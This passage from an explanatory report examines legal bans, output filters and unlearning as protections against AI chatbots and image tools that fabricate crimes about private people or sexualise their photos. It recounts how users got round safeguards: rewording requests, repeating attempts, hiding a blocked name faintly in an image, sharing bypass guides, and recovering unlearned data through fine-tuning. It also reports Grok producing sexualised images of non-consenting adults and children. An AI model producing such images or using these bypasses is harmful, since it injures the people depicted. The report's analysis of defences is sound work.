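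Another objection is that a ban can penalize companies that try to comply. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026), a legal analysis, focuses on strict liability, under which a company can owe a penalty without having intended the result or been careless. Suppose users make a million attempts to undress somebody and a filter stops 99.99 percent of them. A hundred pictures still get through. If each counts as a violation, the company could owe up to $50 million. Under the EU regulation it might owe nothing, because its safeguards would probably count as adequate. Strict liability gives companies a stronger reason to improve their filters, but it also encourages them to refuse harmless requests, such as medical drawings or pictures of people at the beach.

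The European rule has most of the limits that Masnick says Minnesota's lacks. It depends on consent, excludes accidental output and accepts reasonable precautions. American courts would still examine such a law more strictly than European courts would, but a state that copied these limits would have a better chance of keeping its ban. Meanwhile, eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* points out that people in different states may get different versions of the same product.

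### Punishing the person who makes the picture

The EU ban may not apply to the colleague or the stranger. The regulation's ban on use applies to "deployers", and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not count people as deployers when they use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The colleague would break the rule by making a fake nude of the nurse for a business, but perhaps not by making one for fun. Alexandersson's claim that even private individuals may no longer use AI to make intimate pictures of others without consent is therefore doubtful.

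England and Wales have criminal offences that fill this gap. Sharing a fake intimate picture of somebody without their consent has been a crime there since January 2024. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also made it a crime to create such a picture of an adult or to ask somebody else to create it. The stranger would commit the offence by making the picture at home, even without showing it to anyone. The definition of an intimate picture includes those in which only underwear covers the intimate parts, so the law would apply to an edit of the nurse's photo that both the EU ban and the Take It Down Act leave out.

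But a crime that somebody commits alone on their own computer is hard to discover, so in December 2025 the British government also announced plans to outlaw the creation and supply of nudification tools. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU adopt "failure to prevent" liability on the British model, which makes a company responsible for certain wrongs unless it took proper steps to stop them. Under Britain's Bribery Act, for example, a company is guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures against bribery.

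### Sites that ignore the law

A law against tools works best on companies that want to stay in the market. xAI has lawyers and assets, and it sued Minnesota because it expected the state to enforce the law. Köver describes nudification sites that require only an email address and give away the first few pictures. Their operators are often anonymous or outside the EU, and Shultz and colleagues suggest that laws in other countries may already be driving the business underground. A ban could push users from large services with some safeguards to small ones with none. Still, the extra effort will deter at least a few people who would have targeted a colleague on a whim.

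Small operators still depend on larger companies to find customers and collect money, and the Commission began with those companies. On the day the ban took effect, it sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking whether they had assessed the risk that their services spread nudification apps and what they were doing to stop it. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing, but they put pressure on the routes by which most people reach the apps. Shultz and colleagues would go further and give duties to payment providers, web hosts and domain name registrars. They also want search engines to drop a site completely once the authorities have seized it. In their audit, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from a site seized about four months earlier.

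These measures could make nudification tools harder to find and less profitable, but they would not affect the stranger, who already has an open-weights model and doesn't need an app store or a credit card to use it.

### Grok and the rules Europe already had

Another objection to the ban is that Europe may have needed enforcement more than a new law. The scandal that did most to bring about the ban took place on X, Elon Musk's social network, where users had Grok undress real people, including children. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. The Digital Services Act already required X, as a very large platform, to identify and reduce the risks its service creates.

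In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) finds that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material on X a low risk. After examining how the two services are connected, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. If the Commission cannot enforce the law in a case involving child abuse images, which hardly anyone disputes are illegal, it will struggle with more contested harms. US officials are also pressing Europe to enforce the Act less.

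The outcome also matters for the new ban. When an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the AI Act makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining the system. If X can leave Grok out of its reports, the examination has no such assessment to start from. The AI Office may still investigate and impose fines under the AI Act, though, and a violation of the ban is simpler to prove. The Commission can ask whether the system undresses people and whether the safeguards against that were adequate, whereas under the Digital Services Act it has to show that the platform managed its risks badly.

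The Commission's investigation of X matters as much to the nurse under the new law, because a second prohibition helps her little if the Commission does not enforce the first. By early December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

### False text and clothed fakes

None of these bans covers the false conviction in case A, and it would be difficult to write one that did. A nudification tool has almost no use except harm, so banning it deprives the public of very little. No comparable tool exists for false biographies. The landlord used an ordinary chatbot, and Kalai and colleagues' result suggests that a model which always answers will get some facts about obscure people wrong. A ban on systems that foreseeably produce false statements about people would therefore include every chatbot that does not decline when it should.

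Clothed fakes raise a similar problem. The software that could show the nurse stealing medicines also makes films and advertisements, and voice cloning lets people who are losing their speech to illness keep a version of their own voice. Lawmakers could require consent for any realistic depiction of a real person, but they would then need exceptions for satire, news and history, and companies would have to decide whether one applied before the user had published anything. The EU defends its ban as a justified limit on free expression, partly on the grounds that it covers only realistic, sexual pictures of identifiable people made without their consent. Extending the ban to everything that might humiliate the nurse would weaken that defence.

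## Whether blocks find the right person and hold

Whether a company blocks output about the nurse by choice or because a law requires it, the block has to recognise her without catching other people, and it has to hold when a user persists. Most of the public evidence comes from two episodes, one in which ChatGPT refused to write certain names and one in which Grok complied with requests to undress people in photos.

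### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would start to answer a question about him, delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response" before the chat ended. By the standards of a blocklist, this one was hard to get around. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the same thing happened if a user typed the name anywhere in a prompt or asked ChatGPT to read it backwards. Others tried ciphers and riddles. Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) reports that one user entered David Mayer as their own name in the settings and asked ChatGPT to repeat it, which also failed.

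Users soon found more names. OpenAI does not comment on individual cases, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

| Name | Who it belongs to | What is known about the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, and he threatened to sue |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him |
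| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer who tests data-protection rules on himself | Probably a request to delete his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown; he says he did not ask for a block |
| David Faber | American television news anchor | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Several people | OpenAI says one of its tools flagged the name by mistake |

Hood's case is the closest to case A, since ChatGPT had attributed an invented crime to him. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed in April 2023, within Hood's 28-day deadline, to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first encountered the block on his name a few months later and thinks it may have been the earliest such block. The entry for Scorza rests on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, which concludes that OpenAI apparently answered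 one deletion request by putting the person's name on a list.

No consistent rule explains which names ChatGPT blocked. It blocked Turley's name, though he never sued and told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money, but Ars Technica found that ChatGPT would still write his name. Everyone on the list except perhaps Mayer had a public role, and the people with known grievances had a lawyer, a newspaper column or expert knowledge of data-protection law. There is no evidence that OpenAI would have treated a nurse's complaint the same way in 2024.

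OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that a tool had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name. OpenAI lifted that block within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still produced the error.

The New York Times' *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used his name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel, payments and mail for years. OpenAI would not say whether its block on the name was related to him, but his experience with the watch list still shows how a list of names can harm someone who only shares a name on it.

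### Where the block sat

The blocks applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Ars Technica found that the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies build products on its models. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024), a note on a software developer's blog, also describes the interface as entirely unaffected. The filter must therefore have been separate software between the model and the app's users. If the landlord used a tenant-screening service built on the same model, a block of this kind would not stop it from reporting the nurse's conviction. Cuthbertson also found no restriction on Mayer's name at any major search engine or at ChatGPT's main competitors.

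### The other Anna Larsens

A block on a name affects everyone who has it. Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes one of them. If 400 other women are called Anna Larsen, blocking the name to protect the nurse makes ChatGPT less useful to all of them. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that the challenge was to find ways of making shared names unique. Adding the nurse's town or hospital to the entry would only partly solve this problem.

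Strangers can also exploit a block. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture with a blocked name in faint lettering could end a chat, and Ars Technica points out that a website could include such a name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. A longer list of blocked names would give people more names to use this way.

Even the person protected may object. Turley called it chilling for academics to be falsely accused by a program and then "effectively erased" from it. Erasure matters less to the nurse, who gains little from a chatbot knowing about her, but the error message could hurt her. 404 Media counted five threads on a conspiracy forum prompted by ChatGPT's silence about David Mayer. A landlord who gets an error when he enters the nurse's name might well suspect something worse than theft. A service can avoid this by answering that it has no reliable information,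 as it would for any unknown person, instead of showing an error that only blocked names produce.

It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT still has such a list. OpenAI could use a name block to keep its promise to people whose removal requests succeed. Outsiders can easily test whether a professor's name is blocked, but they wouldn't think to test the nurse's.

### False matches between faces

A face distinguishes the nurse from the other Anna Larsens, but a face filter can mistake a stranger for her or for anyone else on the register, so false alarms become more common as the register grows. The table shows the chance of a false alarm, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, for registers of different lengths and for a looser and a stricter filter. While *N* × *f* is small, this chance is close to *N* × *f*, so a register ten times as long blocks about ten times as many innocent photos.

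| People enrolled | Innocent photos blocked if *f* is 1 in a million | Innocent photos blocked if *f* is 1 in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

At a false match rate of one in a million, even a register of 100,000 people, the population of a medium-sized town, would block almost one in ten photos of people who are not on it.

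Abuse is also rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose users upload 10 million photos of faces a day to an image editor with 100,000 people on its register, and 1,000 of those photos show an enrolled person who has not agreed. If the filter catches 95 percent of them, it correctly blocks 950 photos. With *f* at one in a million, it also wrongly blocks about 950,000 others, so only about one block in a thousand is correct. Reducing *f* to one in 100 million cuts the wrong blocks to about 10,000, but fewer than one block in ten would be correct even if the stricter filter still caught all 950.

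A filter that uses face recognition to block images of people who have opted out would probably miss more of them than the best test results suggest. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the best program it tested failed in only about 0.2 percent of searches among 12 million people. But in those searches the program always named its closest candidate, however weak the resemblance, as it might for a detective who then checks the result. A filter can't work that way, because every photo has a closest candidate and it would block every photo. It has to block only matches above a set level of similarity. NIST also tests programs with such a threshold, and when it raises the threshold to reduce false matches, the programs miss more of the people who are in the database.

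The colleague in case B uses a staff portrait, which suits the filter because such photos are usually sharp and taken from the front. If the nurse had enrolled with that image editor, the filter would probably catch the photo even at a strict threshold. A blurred picture from the running club would be more likely to get through.

The formula also assumes that accidental matches are spread evenly, but some people, such as sisters, match each other more often than strangers do. In 2019 NIST found that many programs, when comparing one photo with another, produced false matches for Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces. Programs have improved since, but a service would have to check its own program for such differences, or it could refuse holiday photos mainly from certain groups of customers.

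The harm from a false match depends on what the system does with it. YouTube's likeness detection only adds the video to the enrolled person's review list, so a mistake wastes a little of that person's time. If an image editor refuses a photo because of a false match, the mistake affects a stranger instead, and the editor can hardly explain the refusal without revealing who is on the register.

### What enrolment costs the person

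To join such a register, the nurse has to hand over the face she wants to protect, along with proof of identity like the document YouTube asks for. A company with a million private people on its register would hold their faces and legal names together, and most of them would have some reason to fear fakes, such as a former partner. If the register leaked, she could not change her face the way she could change a password.

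She would also have to repeat this at every company. A register shared by all services would avoid this repetition, but it would be far longer, so there would be more false matches than the table shows, and a single leak would expose everyone on it.

A rule that applies to everyone, such as a refusal to undress anybody, serves the nurse better, provided the service enforces it.

### Grok in January 2026

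Grok has an account on X, where users can publicly ask it to alter pictures. Around the end of December 2025, X added a feature for editing any posted image with one click. On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She thought the bot would never comply, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).

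Three groups tried to count the results. The largest estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse. The centre took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. Its software classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

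A random sample of this size has little sampling error. The total could be off by about 30,000 in either direction, and the figure for children probably lies between 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figures more. The centre included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not look at the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the three million pictures showed a real person who had not agreed, or how many originals were already sexualised.

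Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times analysis, gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, or 41 percent of the images posted over nine days. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. The analysis counted only women and used a conservative method. Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of a separate set of more than 20,000 images. The three counts differ in scope, but all show that this was a main use of the feature, not a rare abuse of it.

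Some of the women were musicians and actresses, and others appeared to be ordinary users, according to Conger and colleagues. One of the centre's examples shows a healthcare worker in uniform.

### What the restrictions changed

X first limited the feature to paying users around January 9, which considerably reduced the number of images. On January 14, the company announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that this rule applied to Grok's X account everywhere, but the wider promise to prevent such pictures of real people covered only places where they are illegal.

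Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But the restrictions did not reach Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. As with the names in ChatGPT, the company had put the block in one product while the model remained available through another. Private access is the greater danger for the nurse, because the colleague does not need to ask in public.

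Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, then tested Grok directly. Reuters reported the test on February 3 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up stories about who the person was, often adding that the person had not agreed.

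Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said the pictures would be used to degrade them. On January 27 and 28, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts. The share fell from 82 to 67 percent, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if xAI had changed nothing. Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed anything. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of its refusals. In others, it returned an error message, did not respond or produced pictures of somebody else.

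One test closely resembled case B. A reporter in London uploaded a photo of a male colleague to Grok, described him as shy, and asked for a picture of him in a bikini to pass round the office as a joke. Grok made the image. The reporter then added that the colleague had suffered abuse as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok made two more images.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, usually with a warning about consent. This is the best evidence in favour of blocking. Companies could evidently refuse such requests in January 2026, even for photos of people they had on no list, so xAI's failure looks more like a choice about its product than a limit of the technology. The test was limited, though, because the reporters did not try to disguise what they wanted and never requested full nudity.

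In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a *Wired* investigation had found explicit pictures of prominent women on Grok's website. xAI removed the links that the investigation had uncovered. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) puts the number of pictures in the dozens, says one of the women is an elected American politician, and adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. In September the Canadian Center for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child abuse material, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). These findings show that Grok's block still fails, but none gives a failure rate, so they can't show whether Grok has improved since January.

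### What the filters count as harm

A filter can also hold and still permit what the person would most want to prevent. On October 1, 2026, *The Guardian* published a test it ran after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted a photo of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody knows which program made that picture. The reporter, Johana Bhuiyan, asked four chatbots to take the hijab off a woman in an AI-generated image. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused at first, because it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but removed the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "western". Claude, which does not edit images, replied that it would not do it in any case.

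According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, and Gemini removed the habit at once and the turban after a change of wording. But ChatGPT and Grok refused to take off a woman's dress. When the reporter asked why, ChatGPT answered that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab was a head covering. It later conceded that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can be a serious violation of her privacy. A chatbot's account of its own rules may be wrong, but here the answers fit the behaviour of the filters, which screened for bare skin.

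Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) cautions that the women in the test did not exist, so the chatbots might have treated a real photo differently. Earlier evidence suggests that many services would remove the hijab from a real photo too. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and portrait services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted covering.

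When Grok refused the request about the dress, it offered to make a "less explicit version", which might replace the dress with underwear or another outfit. The colleague in case B would probably be satisfied with that. The picture would humiliate the nurse at work just as much, but the refusal would still count as a success for the filter, and the EU's ban would not apply because it requires visible intimate parts. A company can widen its rule to cover underwear, as ChatGPT's refusals in the Reuters test suggest OpenAI had done, but it is much harder to list everything else that a particular person would find degrading.

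Sora's consent register ran into this problem even with people who had enrolled. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, switched on the setting that let anyone use her likeness, and then found that a stranger had made a video that showed her pregnant. The stranger's profile showed only women with big pregnant bellies, so she concluded it was fetish content. Willison (2025), in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, calls the problem intractable because there are so many fetishes that a classifier could hardly recognise them all.

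Pregnant women are ordinary subjects for a video, and a filter that blocked them would be absurd. Only the rest of the profile revealed the video's purpose. OpenAI could have looked at the whole account, as Notopoulos did, but it would then have been judging users' motives and would sometimes have been wrong. The consent settings offered a simpler protection because they would have let Notopoulos stop strangers from using her likeness at all.

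### Users who keep trying

Most of these tests show what happens when somebody asks once or twice. Somebody who is determined will ask again in other words. If a filter stops a share *s* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *s*^*n*

| Attempts | Filter stops 67% | Filter stops 95% | Filter stops 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
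| 1 | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |

Real attempts are not independent. A good filter will refuse the same request every time, so the table overstates the risk from a colleague who just repeats it. It may understate the risk from a user who learns from each refusal or follows somebody else's instructions. Security firms that test AI systems by attacking them, including White Circle in September 2026 and Mindgard, have found that users can bypass safeguards at OpenAI, Google and xAI. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reports that newer models may be more prone to producing forbidden nude images.

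A hosted service can limit the number of attempts. It receives every request, so it can suspend an account after three refused attempts to undress the woman in the same photo, without knowing who she is. With a filter that stops 95 percent of attempts, a limit of three would reduce the user's chance of success from 64 percent over 20 tries to 14 percent. The colleague could open a second account, or take the photo to a company that doesn't limit attempts. Switching companies would have been easy in January 2026, because the prompts that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused worked on Grok at least two times out of three.

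## Whether unlearning removes a person

A user can get around a filter by rewording a request or reaching the same model another way. Unlearning would avoid both problems, but only if the weights contain information about the nurse and a developer can remove it.

### What there is to remove

Staufer and Morehouse provide the most direct evidence on ordinary people. Their participants judged GPT-4o's guesses and said whether each detail was available online. If the model had memorised people's web pages, it should have done best on details they had published.

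| Detail | Participants who said it was online | Correct top guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex or gender | 87% | 94% |
| Native language | 66% | 77% |
| Residence | 58% | 29% |
| Academic degree | 87% | 17% |
| Occupation | 83% | 7% |
| Field of work | 73% | 7% |

GPT-4o did well on details that can be guessed from a name and badly on most others, even when those details were online. Staufer and Morehouse still see a sign of recall, because the model's top guesses were right 61 percent of the time for details that participants had seen or put online and 32 percent of the time for the rest. But gender, the easiest detail to guess, makes up about a fifth of the online details, so the gap partly reflects what people choose to publish.

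The method may miss some stored facts, because it tends to cut off values with a fixed format, such as dates and phone numbers. It did extract famous people's birth dates from the larger models, though, so it would probably have found ordinary people's dates if GPT-4o had stored many of them. There is little evidence on the most harmful details, because only four participants checked their phone number, nine a medical condition and three their convictions. GPT-4o got every phone number and medical condition wrong.

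*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found the same pattern earlier. The models it tested seldom produced the right email address for a name if the two had rarely appeared together in the training data. Staufer explains that models tend to lump rarely mentioned people together, which makes it hard to reconstruct anything unique about one of them.

A model's correct answer about a person can come from a stored record, from clues in the person's name, from a combination of indirect clues in the training data, or from what is true of most people. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the output alone is not enough to tell which of these produced it. A company that has only the landlord's screenshot therefore can't know whether its model holds anything to remove.

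Unlearning probably doesn't remove the invented conviction. Staufer and colleagues also gave eight models 100 names that belong to nobody. The models were less confident about these than about famous people, but most still gave stock answers, such as "+1" for a phone number or "ambidextrous" for handedness, sometimes with high confidence. Only Ministral 8B Instruct spread its answers almost evenly over the possibilities. Even if unlearning removed everything a model had learned about a person, the model could therefore be as likely to produce the conviction as before.

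Staufer and Morehouse suggest that rights to correction and erasure should cover whatever a model produces consistently about a person, true or false, but not guesses that change from one query to the next. The nurse would then have to show that the chatbot repeats the conviction across queries, even though a single answer is enough to lose her the flat.

### Sixty invented people

To test removal, researchers have to know exactly what a model has learned, so they usually teach it about invented people. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with both text and images. Its benchmark, IDUnlearn-Bench, contains 60 synthetic people. Each has 25 details, including an address, an ID number and any medication, and about 24 images: six of the face, four of fingerprints, and 14 documents and pictures that connect the person to others.

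Sun and colleagues trained six open-weight models, with 2 to 13 billion weights, on 10,050 simple questions and answers about these people. They then applied seven unlearning methods to remove either one person or five, and tested the models with 4,860 questions covering four kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the question asks for | How it might look for the nurse | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
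| Attribute access | A detail, given a name, face or fingerprint | Where does Anna Larsen live? | 2,520 |
| Identity access | A name, given a detail, document or picture | Who lives on Mill Road? | 1,320 |
| Identity binding | Whether two pieces of evidence belong to one person | Do this face and this payslip belong together? | 480 |
| Identity reconstruction | A connection pieced together from several clues | Who is the friend of the woman in this photo? | 540 |

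The next table shows the results of using the methods to remove five people from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The first four score columns cover those five people, so lower is better. The last covers the 55 people whose information the model should retain.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | Attribute | Identity | Binding | Reconstruction | Attribute, people kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
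| Before learning the profiles | 10% | 21% | 0% | 24% | 10% |
| After learning them | 99% | 70% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| After NPO | 97% | 70% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| After MMUnlearner (language part) | 45% | 49% | 100% | 76% | 94% |
| After R2MU | 12% | 21% | 0% | 24% | 9% |

NPO, which did well on TOFU's invented authors, changed almost nothing here. Sun and colleagues ran each method for a single pass over the data. A longer run might have removed more, but it would probably also have done more damage to the model's answers about the other people.

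The best selective method was a version of MMUnlearner that changes only the weights in the language part of the model that matter most for the people to be forgotten. It cut attribute recall for those people from 98.57 to 44.76 percent and left recall for the other 55 people at 93.68 percent. But it did not reduce reconstruction. The model answered 75.56 percent of the 45 reconstruction questions correctly after the removal, compared with 71.11 percent before, a difference of only two questions.

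One probable reason is that other people's records also link to the forgotten person. Suppose a model has learned that Anna Larsen lives on Mill Road and that a colleague called Maria is her friend. After unlearning, the model is unlikely to answer "Mill Road" when asked where Anna lives. But if it hasn't unlearned Maria's records too, it may still name Anna when asked about Maria's friends.

Many facts also survived unlearning when the question was reversed. Sun and colleagues tested details that each model could match to a person in both directions before unlearning. Afterwards, Qwen3-VL-4B could give the detail for 40 percent of the names, but it could give the name for every detail. The figures were 17 and 67 percent for the 2-billion-weight version, and 4 and 60 percent for the 8-billion-weight version. A model might therefore refuse to say where the nurse lives but still name her when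 asked who lives on Mill Road. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, names were harder to recover than details, so developers have to test both directions.

R2MU, which disrupts the model's internal state, brought all four scores for the forgotten people down to roughly their levels before training. But recall for the 55 people it should have kept also fell, from 100 to 9.09 percent, so in effect it wiped out all 60 profiles. Its developers designed it for text alone, which may explain part of the failure.

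Some other results were better. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version of MMUnlearner that changes the vision part of the model cut attribute recall for the five people to 26 percent and reconstruction to 13 percent, while recall for the other people stayed at 94 percent. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the version that changes the language part cut recall for the five people to 14 percent and reconstruction to 33 percent, both close to the scores from before the model learned the profiles, but recall for the others fell to 64 percent. No method was best on every model, so a developer can't rely on tests run on a different model.

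Sun and colleagues also warn that removing one kind of access can strengthen another. On the smallest Qwen model, the language version of MMUnlearner reduced attribute recall but raised the binding score for the forgotten people from 43 to 93 percent. However, the model may just have become more likely to say "yes", which is the correct answer to every binding question. The score for the people who should stay in the model also rose, from 34 to 74 percent.

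### Shared facts and unique ones

Across 15 runs of MMUnlearner, the models could still give some facts about the forgotten people much more often than others.

| Detail | Still recoverable by at least one route |
| --- | --- |
| Gender | 100% |
| Medication | 98.67% |
| Nationality | 82.67% |
| Date of birth | 41.33% |
| Address | 32.00% |
| ID number | 30.67% |

The difference comes from repetition. Of the 60 people, 41 take no medication. A method that removes five people usually keeps training the model on the others, which reinforces the answer "none", so the model gives that answer for a forgotten person too. An ID number appears in only one person's record, so once its link to that person weakens, little is left to restore it.

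A model that had never seen the forgotten people would probably also guess "none", so when a shared fact survives, unlearning hasn't always failed. The nurse's street is more like an ID number, the kind of detail these methods remove best, but about a third of addresses still survived.

Sun and colleagues also compared removing one person with removing five. In 16 of 20 comparisons, the models revealed more about the forgotten people after five removals, and Sun and colleagues conclude that tests with a single person understate the problem. However, the amount of damage to the model can also differ between the two runs. With the language version of MMUnlearner on Qwen3-VL-4B, recall for the other people was 69 percent after removing one person and 94 percent after removing five. The greater damage in the one-person run would also explain why the model retained less about that person.

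### Bringing forgotten material back

Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and RWKU, shaped most research on removing information about people from models. TOFU used invented authors. RWKU used 200 famous people about whom models already had information, and gave each unlearning method only a name to work from. TOFU tested removal by asking questions and checking the answers, and RWKU added trick questions. Newer tests also let the tester look inside the model or train it further.

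*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 unlearning methods on real personal details from the Enron emails, about 500,000 messages, made public by a regulator, from employees of a collapsed American energy company. It also used 424 questions about the birth dates and birthplaces of authors in the TOFU dataset. To see whether the details returned, the researchers questioned the models directly, then added examples to the prompt, and finally fine-tuned the models. Most methods had mainly changed the last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged, which made the details easy to recover. The researchers also tried two improvements of their own, but fine-tuning still recovered 32.19 percent of the details with one and 30.39 percent with the other.

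Their comparison also counts against training a model to answer "I don't know", the approach that seemed to suit case A best. The original answer was much easier to recover after methods that supply a substitute than after methods that only suppress it. This hardly matters for an invented conviction, because there is nothing to recover, but it would matter for Mill Road.

Chen and colleagues gave the methods only part of the private data, as a developer would if they couldn't find every mention of the nurse. Forgetting did spread to details the methods had not seen, but where it spread would be hard to predict. Whether two people had emailed each other made almost no difference (a correlation of −0.04). Forgetting tended to spread between details that had pushed the model's weights in similar directions during training (0.73). Making a model forget one forum post about the nurse therefore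 doesn't ensure that it forgets the others.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods on 400 fake people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They measured the error when somebody asks the unlearned model directly, α, and the error that remains after an auditor with full access tries to recover the answers, β. The difference, α − β, measures how much information the method hid rather than removed. For a six-character postcode, the error is the share of characters that are wrong. If the model gets all six wrong, α is 1. If the auditor then recovers five, β is 1/6 and the difference is 0.83.

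After one common unlearning method, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the auditor could still recover up to 97 percent of the postcodes from the model's internal scores. Hu and colleagues call their audit simple and expect that better ones would find more. Rounding the weights to fewer digits had undone unlearning in earlier tests of general knowledge, but it recovered little of this private information.

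Some methods that researchers call unlearning don't change the model's weights. They add instructions to the prompt or adjust the output, and Hu and colleagues point out that the information then stays fully recoverable. *CURaTE* (2026) favours leaving the weights unchanged so that a developer can act on each request immediately. That may be sensible, but it means the method blocks the information rather than removing it.

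Researchers also test for relearning, in which a little further training brings back the forgotten material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work from 2024 that recovered more than 88 percent of the removed knowledge this way. It adds that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning by accident.

Any model will learn a fact if somebody teaches it again, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the fact was still there. The speed of recovery is more informative. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's remaining error over the first *K* steps of relearning:

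delay = Σ (e_t − e*), for t = 0 to *K*

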